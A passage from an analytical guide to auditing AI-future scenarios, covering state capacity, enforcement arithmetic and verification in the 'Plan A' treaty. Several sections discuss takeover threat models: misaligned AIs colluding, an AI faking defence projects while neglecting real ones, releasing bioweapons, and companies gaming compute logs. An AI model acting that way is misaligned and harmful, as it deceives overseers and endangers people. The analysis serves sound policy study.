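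Poudyal paired every scenario with every university, which made 75 cases, and checked each for a complete route to an accountable decision: a person with the authority to decide, criteria, a usable procedure, safeguards for those affected, and a way to review the decision. A statement of principle could not make up for a missing decision-maker. The universities had a complete route in 16 of the 25 cases where AI assisted a person, four of the 25 where it carried out a delegated task, and none of the 25 where it acted on its own.

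The documents always named somebody responsible, at least in general terms, but in 50 of the 75 cases they didn't give that person or office adequate criteria or a clear procedure. A scenario can have the same gap. If its only account of a dangerous model's approval is that "the regulator reviews it", it assumes that the regulator has adequate criteria and a clear procedure.

An auditor could test where a fictional regulator stops working by making one of its tasks, such as checking safety reports, harder in steps. At first, a company's staff write the reports. Later, an AI writes them and the staff check them, and eventually nobody at the company understands them. At each step, the auditor asks who at the regulator decides, and on what grounds.

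Poudyal coded all the cases alone and studied documents rather than behaviour. The strict scoring also made failure likely in the most futuristic cases, because few universities write rules for things that don't exist yet. The study shows which cases written rules don't cover, but a sensible dean might handle such a case well, and a scenario's author may still argue that officials would improvise.

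### Whether the techniques work

Most of the experiments on these techniques test the premortem, and Collins calls even that literature thin. Klein's article cites only one study, from 1989, as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out that participants gave about 30 percent more reasons, and that the study never assessed the quality of those reasons.

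In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 students assessed a university's plan for a swine flu lockdown under one of five conditions. Collins reports that the premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group after the students suggested improvements. In a later experiment with 53 students, reported in *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (d = 0.81, a large effect). A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group. An experiment that small could easily have missed a difference, but the result is some encouragement for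 an auditor who has no team.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and these experiments did not test that. Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 experiment, which Collins also describes, comes closer to showing an improvement. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics judged the results. Teams that used a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and were better at spotting the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real case the exercise was based on.

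*Improving Planning*, a 2017 master's thesis by Peabody, has more mixed results. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military method, and took no longer. When 72 people assessed their own groups' plans, the premortem produced about as many reasons for failure as simply asking for the worst case. When 82 people assessed an unfamiliar plan in a third experiment, the premortem produced more reasons than the worst-case question. The premortem may help most with plans people don't already know well. None of these experiments involved predicting what a government would do.

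The evidence from intelligence analysis is less encouraging, partly because researchers have hardly tested the key assumptions check by itself. In a 2016 RAND report, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that American intelligence agencies had not systematically evaluated the structured techniques they teach. In their small pilot study, reports that used such techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes, which is useful but doesn't make the reports more accurate.

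In 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the accuracy of 50 intelligence analysts on a probability problem. Half had trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with every possible explanation. They were slightly less accurate than the other half, who used no particular method. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 percent. The problem had a known answer, unlike most questions about future treaties, but the result is still a good reason for an auditor to collect several people's estimates separately, before they discuss the scenario, and average them.

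## State capacity: what scenarios assume governments can do

State capacity is a government's ability to find out what is happening, decide, and carry out its decisions. Scenario writers tend to describe only the deciding. Players in RAND's Los Angeles game raised the option of shutting down vulnerable computer systems across the country. The president's advisers could decide to do this within an hour, but officials would then have to find the systems, reach their owners, and have a legal right to switch them off.

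### Definitions and measures

In 1984, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A medieval king might execute a courtier at will but could not have collected an income tax from every village. A modern democracy can tax every household, even though its leaders have much less despotic power. State capacity is close to Mann's infrastructural power.

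In 2013, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and deliver services, whether or not it is democratic. He suggested judging bureaucracies by their resources and skills, and by their autonomy, meaning how much politicians leave them to decide. Officials with too little autonomy follow detailed rules when they should use judgement, while those with too much may pursue their own aims.

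Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman (2021) looked for what existing measures of state capacity have in common. They distinguished three abilities: raising revenue, keeping order by force, and administering. They used a statistical model to combine indicators of all three into one score for each country and year.

Such scores are useful for comparing countries over decades, but an auditor can't use them to judge whether a particular agency could test a particular AI model, because agencies of the same government differ widely. It helps to break capacity into five parts and ask about each one wherever a government acts in the scenario.

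| Part | What to ask | A typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Information | How do officials learn what has happened? | A law limits the size of training runs, but nobody has to report them |
| Expertise | Who in government can judge it? | Only the company understands its own safety report |
| Money | Who pays, and from which year's budget? | An inspectorate opens in the month the legislature creates it |
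| Legal authority | Which law lets officials act, and could a court stop them? | The president "orders a pause" at a private company |
| Speed | How long does it take to act? | The rules arrive after the model they cover is obsolete |

More of one part of state capacity doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of another. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes how even a simple government website needs approval from several layers of officials before launch. Usually nobody above the team building it knows which security controls matter. The team therefore spends time on paperwork that it could have spent on testing, and the software ends up less secure. More money would not solve this, and more reviewers might make it worse.

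### Telling capacity apart from will, size and regime

A government that does nothing about AI may be unable or unwilling to act. The two are hard to separate when one causes the other. Between 2010 and 2018, Congress cut the budget of the American tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, by about a fifth after inflation. The agency lost about a fifth of its staff and audited far fewer people. In 2018, even a determined director could not have restored the old audit rate that year, because Congress had earlier chosen not to fund it. A shortage of trained staff like this is a lack of capacity in a scenario that covers a few months, but mostly a choice in one that covers five years.

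A government's capacity also differs from its size. Singapore's government spends a smaller share of national income than most rich democracies, yet it scores near the top for effectiveness. Governments that rely on contractors are harder to classify, since they may be small on paper but able to do a great deal. They keep that capacity only while the contractors cooperate. In *AI 2027*, the US government learns most of what it knows about OpenBrain's systems from OpenBrain, so it would lose much of its information in a dispute with the company.

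Authoritarian governments can look more capable than they are because they can give orders that democracies can't. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported impossible harvests because their superiors punished bad news. The state had the power to take grain from almost every village but little information about the real harvest, and it kept collecting on the basis of false figures while tens of millions of people starved. If a scenario has Beijing controlling its AI companies better than Washington controls OpenBrain, the author should explain how Beijing finds out what is happening inside those companies.

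### The symmetry test

Many scenarios make companies, hackers or rogue AIs vastly more capable within a few years. An auditor applies the symmetry test by checking whether government agencies and other defenders in the same scenario can also use the new technology, and if not, why not. For example, an author who gives hackers an AI that finds flaws in any program should say whether the people who maintain the program have one too.

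A scenario can pass even if defenders gain less than attackers, as long as it gives a reason for the difference that a reader can check. For example, companies might refuse to sell to the agency, the agency might be unable to trust the AI, or a law might forbid using it on secret files. "Governments are slow" is too general a reason, because how much slowness matters depends on how fast everything else moves.

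A simple formula shows this. Suppose the best AI doubles in capability every d months and an agency always uses a version that is L months old. The best AI is then ahead of the agency's by a factor of

2^(L/d).

With a delay of 18 months and a doubling time of six months, the factor is 2³, or 8. If the doubling time falls to two months and the delay stays the same, the factor is 2⁹, or 512. These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, since capability isn't a single quantity and a defense doesn't have to be as sophisticated as the attacker it stops. But the same procurement office might be a nuisance in one scenario and a fatal weakness in another, depending on how fast the technology improves. To give defenders a chance, a scenario would have to assume a shorter delay or slower technological progress.

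Hopeful scenarios can fail the test too. If regulators use AI to read every company's records, companies can use AI to write records that look innocent.

### Buterin's case against *AI 2027*

Three months after *AI 2027* appeared, Vitalik Buterin applied much the same test to its race ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario describes but accepts its timetable for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario's own graphics show cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Kokotajlo replied point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), and several other researchers joined in. Buterin's argument has five premises, and the two sides disagree about some much more than others.

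**The new technology reaches people other than the leader.** In the race ending, the strongest AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories by 2030. Buterin infers that the second-strongest AI could at least install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then. Kokotajlo sees no contradiction, because nearly all the AIs inventing this technology belong to OpenBrain or its Chinese rival DeepCent, and these AIs work together towards misaligned goals. He imagines that in 2028 the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors, but concedes that the race ending doesn't describe this.

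This is a hidden assumption in the strict sense, and it concerns institutions. Large mergers normally need approval from competition authorities, and rivals can sue. Even driving competitors out of business with better products takes time and can attract regulators. A government afraid of China may well allow the consolidation, but the scenario needs an argument for this, because Buterin's objection is much stronger if the government wouldn't allow it.

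**The defences would work.** In the race ending, the AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin proposes cleaner air, tests that detect infection within hours, and stronger immune defences. In his illustrative figures, cleaner air cuts transmission fourfold, testing threefold and immunity 1.5-fold. Together they cut it 18-fold, within his stated range of 10 to 20, which is supposed to stop even measles. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction lowers this to between 0.7 and 1, so outbreaks would die out. A tenfold reduction leaves it at 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would still spread. The claim therefore holds only towards the top of the range, and only if nearly everyone has the protection.

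Buterin also expects defenders to win eventually in cybersecurity, since developers with good AI could find every serious bug before releasing a program. Part of the evidence, a falling trend in bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, is weak. A better argument is that if millions of superintelligent programmers can't write secure code for critical systems, they are less capable than the scenario claims. To counter persuasion, Buterin wants people, starting with politicians and officials, to have their own AI that warns them of manipulation.

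Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of killing people than any humans can think of. This may be true, but the objection makes the scenario harder to test, because it can't be refuted by listing defences.

**The scenario assumes people would install the defences in time.** The problem with this assumption is procurement. Buterin admits that large parts of government still run on pen and paper, but expects the scenario's efficiency gains to overcome this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting advanced AI, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before such cases appeared. His point is that societies rarely build defences in advance and often fail to do so even after a disaster.

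Delay affects both sides, though. Kokotajlo thinks that defenders six months behind the leading AI would probably lose. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeovers, replied that an AI planning a takeover would also need years to build robots and factories, so a six-month delay might not matter much. Under the symmetry test, an author who includes realistic delays for building inspections must also include them for a rogue AI's construction projects.

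**Defenders would have AI they could trust.** Kokotajlo's most important reply is that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Officials in that ending use a lot of AI, but it comes from the systems that are plotting against them. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but expects any company that worked to align its AI to fall further behind than that.

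Secrecy makes this worse. A misaligned AI could run many showy defence projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of 50 promising defences and treating it as suspicious if the AI had missed any good ones. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what counted as suspicious, and compared this to the public's failure to make OpenAI reform its governance. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought the comparison would change if all of OpenBrain's staff demanded the defences, and Kokotajlo accepted this. The remaining disagreement was about whether people inside the company would distrust an AI its leaders had already declared safe.

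Buterin argues that a partial defence is enough, because an AI in a strong position would not risk an attack that might fail. Kokotajlo agrees that real events would probably be messier than the scenario's sudden, clean victory, but says that a country could survive the attack and then lose the war. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers and still face an army of robots from the two largest economies.

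Buterin names three conditions for a successful defence against an AI. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must not be able to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. The first condition is about institutions, while the other two are largely technical. Buterin says the first may or may not be met, since governments might all depend on one supplier or might develop their own systems.

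The charge of contradiction fails because one group can own every new invention. But the exchange shows how much the race ending depends on competitors disappearing and on there being no trustworthy AI. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that the top American companies were no more than two months apart. This is evidence against a lone leader, but not against the claim that all their AIs might be misaligned. Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of about five pages, and predicted that it would be hard to say who builds the defensive tools before OpenBrain's AI starts to obstruct them. That request is fair, but the original scenario should also explain how the competitors disappear.

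### The same test on *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor assume much more helpful institutions, which slow the spread of AI and adapt as it spreads. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In medicine and other risky fields, regulators and cautious professionals slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate why this caution makes sense with an American tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. When harm occurs, the two expect new rules like the automatic trading halts introduced after the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

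They also name an exception, social media, which regulators have handled badly and where even researchers can't agree on what did the harm. Regulators have done well with self-driving cars, where everyone can see who caused a crash. They add that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. They had seen no such case in important tasks by 2025, and they consider the speed of adoption key to track. An audit can use that speed as a signpost for an assumption on which much of the essay depends.

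In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious. Few hospitals had bought advanced prediction tools, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. The groups that matter most in its scenario are AI companies, the government and the armed forces, none of which needs hospitals to approve its use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that counting users exaggerates adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Both figures are now old. More importantly, the two sides measure different things. A doctor who asks one question a week counts fully in a survey of users but adds very little to the hours of use, even though that question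 may decide a patient's treatment.

The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. If officials adopt AI that quickly, scenario authors, including the Project itself, have less reason to assume that agencies fall behind for lack of it. Using a chatbot doesn't show that an agency can inspect a data centre, but the evidence about doctors' use of AI has a similar limitation.

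For *AI as Normal Technology*, the symmetry test has to run in the other direction: if institutions slow down useful applications of AI, do they also slow down attackers, and do they slow down defenders? In a follow-up from May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can skip the slow process of changing an organisation. Defenders often have to go through it. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI for diagnosis may take nearly as long to adopt it for protecting its computers, and the same committees may have to approve both. So the slowness that protects workers from sudden change could leave schools, hospitals and power grids exposed, all of which the follow-up lists among the systems that are poorly defended now.

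Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want governments to fund security testing for organisations that can't afford it, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and build early warning systems. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few actors. They expect nonproliferation to gain a few months at most, because open models are so close behind the best closed ones.

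They acknowledge the difficulty. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to work together, and somebody to pass on warnings quickly. They write that the federal government is not known for being good at such tasks, and that decades of added veto points and procedures have weakened American state capacity. Even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing, they could not point to any concrete federal action by May 2026. The assumption that governments can build resilience is therefore now explicit, but the essay's calm outlook still depends on it.

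Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusions depend on state capacity to different degrees. Their prediction that AI will change the economy slowly holds even if the government is incompetent, because a slow bureaucracy also delays adoption. Their claim that societies can handle misuse without drastic intervention probably fails in that case. They seem to agree, since they warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. A reader who accepts their economic forecast should therefore judge their view of risk separately.

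### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three members of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, the AI researcher who had brought them together. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement. Both sides agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI systems that can do virtually everything humans can, at least as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if such systems arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. So their disagreement is largely about whether and when that happens, and much less about what institutions should do.

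Both recommend that governments hire technical experts who can track the industry, test models, and coordinate defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves. They support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and the use of AI by defenders. They also say a rapid rise in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret, and that governments should watch for one.

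These are recommendations, so they don't show that the two camps expect governments to become more capable. Neither camp predicts that governments will follow them, and each has written elsewhere that governments often don't. For an auditor, the statement is most useful as evidence that two camps with opposite expectations about AI both regard expertise and information as scarce.

The signatories say they are also working on ways to tell early which of their futures is coming. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests two tests about institutions. One is whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, or harm grows faster than oversight. The other is whether law, schools and labour markets adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Using either test as a signpost would require numbers, such as how many serious incidents a regulator resolves each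 quarter and how many new ones it receives.

### How climate researchers made capacity explicit

Climate modellers had the same problem earlier. Climate Analytics (2019), a research institute, pointed out that an IPCC report on the oceans had quantified adaptation to rising seas only for a case with minimal financial, social and political barriers. Protection on that scale could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the barriers would be considerable.

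Many climate studies use the shared socioeconomic pathways, five stories about how the world might develop this century. The stories describe institutions in words, such as "effective" or "uneven". Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2020), in *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*, turned the words into numbers. They began with the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which draw on surveys of citizens, companies and experts, and averaged the six indicators, including government effectiveness and control of corruption, into a score from 0 to 1. Using data on 173 countries from 1995 to 2015, they then estimated this equation:

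governance = β₁ × ln(income per person) + β₂ × education + β₃ × gender gap in schooling + country effect + year effect + error.

The country effect covers lasting differences between countries that the other factors don't explain, and the year effect covers worldwide changes. The pathways already had projections for income and schooling, so the researchers could use these in the equation to calculate governance up to 2100.

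In the "rocky road" pathway of rival, inward-looking states, around three billion people, or 30 percent of the world's population, still live under weak governance in 2050, meaning a governance score below the 2015 median. The number is about 1.5 billion in the "middle of the road" pathway and close to zero in the sustainable "green road" pathway.

Part of this spread comes from an assumption that the researchers added to match the stories. In the green road, the unexplained differences between countries shrink until every country reaches a high standard in 2130, while in the rocky road they never shrink. The equation also describes a correlation and doesn't show that growth causes good government. Andrijevic and colleagues identify another weakness, "scenario optimism": no country's development goes backwards in any pathway, although Syria's had recently collapsed.

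AI forecasters can use the idea, but they should be careful about applying the equation. If AI doubled incomes in two years, the equation would automatically give better governments two years later, even though its data come from countries that grew over decades while they trained officials and built courts. Even in the fastest-developing pathways, countries need about 30 years on average to improve their capacity to adapt to climate change. In a scenario as short as *AI 2027*, ordinary development would hardly change what governments can do, so any large improvement needs a separate explanation.

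In *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024) ran 20 scenarios on eight global models of energy and climate. These models normally calculate the cheapest way to cut emissions, on the assumption that every government can carry it out. Bertram and colleagues capped how high a carbon price each region could impose and how fast it could cut emissions, with tighter caps where projected government effectiveness was lower.

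| Assumptions | Result with the greatest possible effort |
|---|---|
| No institutional limits | About a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C |
| Institutional limits | A 5–45% chance of staying below 1.6°C |
| Governance frozen at 2020 levels, with technical limits and slow changes in energy demand | A 30–50% chance of staying below 2°C |

Institutional limits affected the necessary carbon price more than technological limits did. In most models, limits on how fast the world could build solar plants, wind farms and other equipment changed the price by less than a factor of two. Institutional limits raised it two- to threefold in the most capable countries, which had to do more because others could do less. Both kinds of limit together raised it three- to fourfold, because those countries needed the equipment sooner.

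The range of 5 to 45 percent is wide, partly because the models give different results. The caps are also stylised, as nobody has measured the highest carbon price that a government of a given quality can sustain. The study is better evidence that much of the hopeful result depended on a hidden assumption than it is evidence of the true odds. Other audits could easily copy its method of running the same scenario with unlimited capacity, with capacity that improves at a believable rate, and with capacity frozen at today's level.

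In an invented example, an agency tests AI models with 40 evaluators in teams of five. Each evaluation takes six weeks, and the year has 48 working weeks, so the eight teams can complete 64 evaluations a year. If five companies each build one new model a month, the agency can test all 60. If AI speeds up research and each company builds one a week, there are 240 models, and the agency can test only 27 percent of them at its original capacity. If the agency uses AI to halve the time per evaluation, it can test 53 percent. To test them all, each team would need to finish an evaluation in eight working days. An author who writes that "the agency tests every model" could state which of these cases the scenario assumes.

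### Assumed and actual capacity

Three public bodies are the obvious starting point for a realistic version. Their published figures date from 2024 and 2025, so an auditor working in late 2026 should check for newer ones, but the differences between the bodies are large.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff (2025) | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024, under its earlier name) | Over 125 staff, including lawyers and policy specialists (2025) |
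| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | Legal right to demand documents and access |
| Sanctions | None at its founding | None at its founding | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The British institute has had the most money for testing, and the European office has the most power. The American centre began with little of either, although most of the leading companies are in the United States. No single body combined all five parts of capacity, but scenarios that mention "the regulator" often describe one with British expertise, European legal powers and American jurisdiction.

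The EU can apply its AI rules much faster than it can change them. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, and since August 2026 the Act has allowed the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations notes that the Act took over three years to pass, will be difficult to amend, and leaves out subjects such as defence. Bodies that test models under agreements with companies can start as soon as a company gives them access, but the company decides when that is and how long they have.

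*AI 2027* is fairly realistic by this comparison. Its British institute is not told about systems that OpenBrain uses only internally, and a body that depends on a company's agreement could easily find itself in that position. European law might not help much either, because its duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, and Agent-4 does its damage inside an American company before anyone sells it. The slowdown ending is less realistic in this respect, because a government with very few evaluators of its own becomes able to oversee a superhuman AI within weeks by bringing in outside researchers. An auditor should ask how many such researchers exist, how many already work for OpenBrain's competitors, and how long their security clearances would take.

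The harmonised laws in "Plateau" require officials to know how much computation went into a model. The EU already makes companies report this for models above its threshold, so that requirement is more believable for the EU than for the United States. For *AI as Normal Technology*, these three bodies are only a small part of what matters. Its outlook depends at least as much on whether a county hospital can afford to fix its software. An institute that tests frontier models can warn the hospital about a new danger but has no budget to repair the hospital's computers.

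## Enforcement: what scenarios assume about making rules stick

To enforce a rule it has passed, a government has to detect breaches, identify the culprits, decide to punish them, and carry out the punishment. Scenario writers often design the rule carefully and then have everyone obey it, without describing any of these steps.

Having a law is different from enforcing it. Most countries forbid drivers to use a hand-held phone, but many drivers do it anyway. Obedience doesn't prove enforcement either. A company might test its models for dangerous abilities because its customers insist, and would keep testing if the legislature repealed the law. An auditor can tell these cases apart by asking what would happen to a company that stopped testing.

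### When breaking a rule pays

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a choice that people make by weighing costs and benefits. On this view, a rule deters someone if

p × C > G,

where p is the chance of punishment, C is what the punishment costs the offender, and G is what the offender gains by breaking the rule. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 40, the chance of punishment has to exceed 10/40, or 25 percent.

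An offender escapes if any one of the four steps fails, so the chance of punishment is the product of the chances that each step succeeds. Suppose inspectors detect 70 percent of breaches and identify the culprit in 70 percent of those, and governments decide to punish half the culprits. Even if every punishment then succeeds, the chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 24.5 percent. A penalty of 40 then has an expected value of only 9.8, which is less than the gain from cheating. Yet each figure sounds respectable, and a scenario built on them would probably seem to describe strict enforcement.

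Raising the penalty may not fix this, because governments hesitate to impose a punishment that seems excessive or that hurts themselves. A penalty of 41 would be enough here if they were just as willing to impose it. But if doubling the penalty to 80 makes them half as willing to use it, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.25 × 80, which is 9.8 again.

The formula leaves out two things that matter for AI. Offenders respond to how likely they think punishment is, which may differ from how likely it actually is. The punishment also has to come in time. A country that gains a decisive military advantage from secret AI research may become too powerful for anyone to punish, so a high chance of discovery two years later would not deter it.

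### How Plan A would find the chips

Plan A takes enforcement more seriously than most scenarios do. It assumes that the United States and China will both cheat on their agreement to slow AI down if they can. The AI Futures Project revises its figures, so an auditor should record which version of the website they come from. One version appeared on 11 July 2026, two days after publication.

In the introduction on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains how the two governments would take control of the chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check that they comply. They would then locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use a whole power plant's electricity, and chip companies'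 sales records should lead to the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments would find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. Each country would move its chips into licensed data centres that the other's auditors can inspect.

The auditors would need equipment that Alexander thought would take one or two years to prepare. In December 2026, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were still not ready. A treaty to pause training would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down at first and relying on inspectors and satellites. Lui (2026) points out in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that Plan A would start with the easier task of checking that data centres only run finished models, and verify training later.

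One possible enforcement tool measures the electric current a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether these measurements can reveal undeclared training. The check relies on reference data, and the study also examines what happens when those data are incomplete or corrupt. Rival governments using such a tool would have to agree on who collects the reference data and who protects them.

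Kokotajlo does not trust ordinary auditors. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he points out that a company could do something dangerous in the month between two visits, or persuade a few officials that it was harmless. He therefore wants research data centres to publish their activity as it happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments can look for violations too. Some of his co-authors thought a more normal form of auditing would probably be enough.

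In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote Plan A, studied a simpler scheme in which companies log what they use their chips for and publish the totals. They concluded that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to game it. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If all of that error were hidden research, it would be four times the share of chips that Plan A expects to miss. Plan A's monitoring would be more intrusive than company logs, but an auditor should still ask how much could go unnoticed inside the licensed data centres.

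### What the missing chips could do

One branch of Plan A has the Chinese Communist Party hide smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. Plan A works out how much electricity the site would need, how the chips would reach it and how fast its research would go. The plan can still work if nobody catches such a project, as long as the project is too small to overtake the open ones.

Alexander reports an estimate that the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Such estimates depend on how much a cut in computing power would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Larsen estimates that the explosion would take about six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The table roughly extends that ratio to other cuts, assuming the explosion would take one year with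 all the chips.

| Share of chips hidden | Central estimate | With Larsen's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 26 years | 10–44 years |
| 5% | 10 years | 5–15 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 3.5–8 years |

The first row agrees with the estimate of more than a decade. In the last row, the secret project would probably finish before 2040, the plan's expected date of readiness for superintelligence. The plan therefore depends on the 98.5 percent figure. Finding 90 percent of all chips would be an excellent result for most inspectorates, but it might not be enough here.

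The table also assumes that the secret project gets no help, but Plan A makes AI research public, which would help it a great deal. The plan is meant to limit this help by having the open projects improve mainly through more chips, which a secret project can't copy. Larsen says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. He also says the plan depends somewhat on governments eventually agreeing about whether thieves could steal a finished model.

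An auditor should also check what the 98.5 percent is a share of. At the start of 2029, the scenario's world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. According to Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, China has 8 percent of that before the deal, or about 16 million. Losing track of 1.5 percent of China's chips would leave the equivalent of 240,000 unaccounted for. Losing track of 1.5 percent of the world's chips, if all the missing ones were in China, would leave 3 million, nearly a fifth of the country's stock. The project beneath the power station has about 500,000, which is more than the first figure but well below the second.

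Kokotajlo's more general reply to people who fear covert projects is that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's companies, with far more chips, to get there within months. The people most worried about cheating should therefore worry even more about having no agreement. This is a good argument for preferring Plan A to a race, but it gives no reason to think the plan's enforcement would work.

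### Mutually assured compute destruction

If the agreement collapsed after several years, both countries would have many more chips than before and could race to superintelligence much faster. Plan A deals with this through mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can disable the other's new data centres.

Kokotajlo describes two ways for the United States and China to enforce a deal on AI, and recommends using both. In the first, American chips stop working unless they keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips need one from the United States. The second is cruder but harder to get around. The United States builds its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China builds its own in a country within America's reach, such as Canada. If the deal breaks down, each side can seize the other's data centres, though Kokotajlo expects the staff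 to destroy the chips first. He hopes seizing them would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

The idea resembles an earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Both ideas borrow from nuclear deterrence but threaten machines instead of the population. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on attacks that states could already attempt, such as hacking or bombing a data centre, so their version needs no treaty. Under Plan A, however, the two governments agree to build the means of destruction in advance. Plan A also assumes that any government that destroys its rival's data centres will lose its own.

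That last feature is deliberate. Kokotajlo wants destruction to cost too much for anyone to use it over a tariff, but not too much to use it to stop a takeover. An auditor has to ask whether such a middle range exists.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is unmistakable. Radar stations in Canada, Greenland and Siberia can detect missiles, and each side knows the other can see them. A dangerous advance in AI gives no such signal. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree to judge whether one had occurred.

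The critic adds that leaders would then expect the threat to be used for other purposes. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres. An unstable president might trigger it for no good reason. Leaders who foresee this might refuse to sign.

Kokotajlo accepts much of the argument about signals. He told 80,000 Hours that his greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He thinks this risk comes with building superintelligence at all, and that the plan at least gives regulators more time and information. Because research is public under the plan, a rival company can explain why a project is dangerous while the company running it argues that it is safe. He says anyone who finds this inadequate should favour halting AI development altogether.

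Public research would make it easier to detect a dangerous project and identify whose it is, but deciding to punish would still be hard. Suppose governments detect 95 percent of violations, identify the culprit in 99 percent of those, and go through with the destruction in one in five of the cases where they know the culprit. The chance of punishment is then about 19 percent, lower than in the first example, even though detection there was much weaker.

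In the Forethought essay, Davidson argues that the nuclear analogy works against Plan A. Fear of retaliation discourages a country from launching nuclear weapons, but under Plan A it would also discourage a country from destroying a cheat's data centres, because the country would then lose its own. If the United States cheats, China can either join the race and keep its chips or punish the United States and lose most of them.

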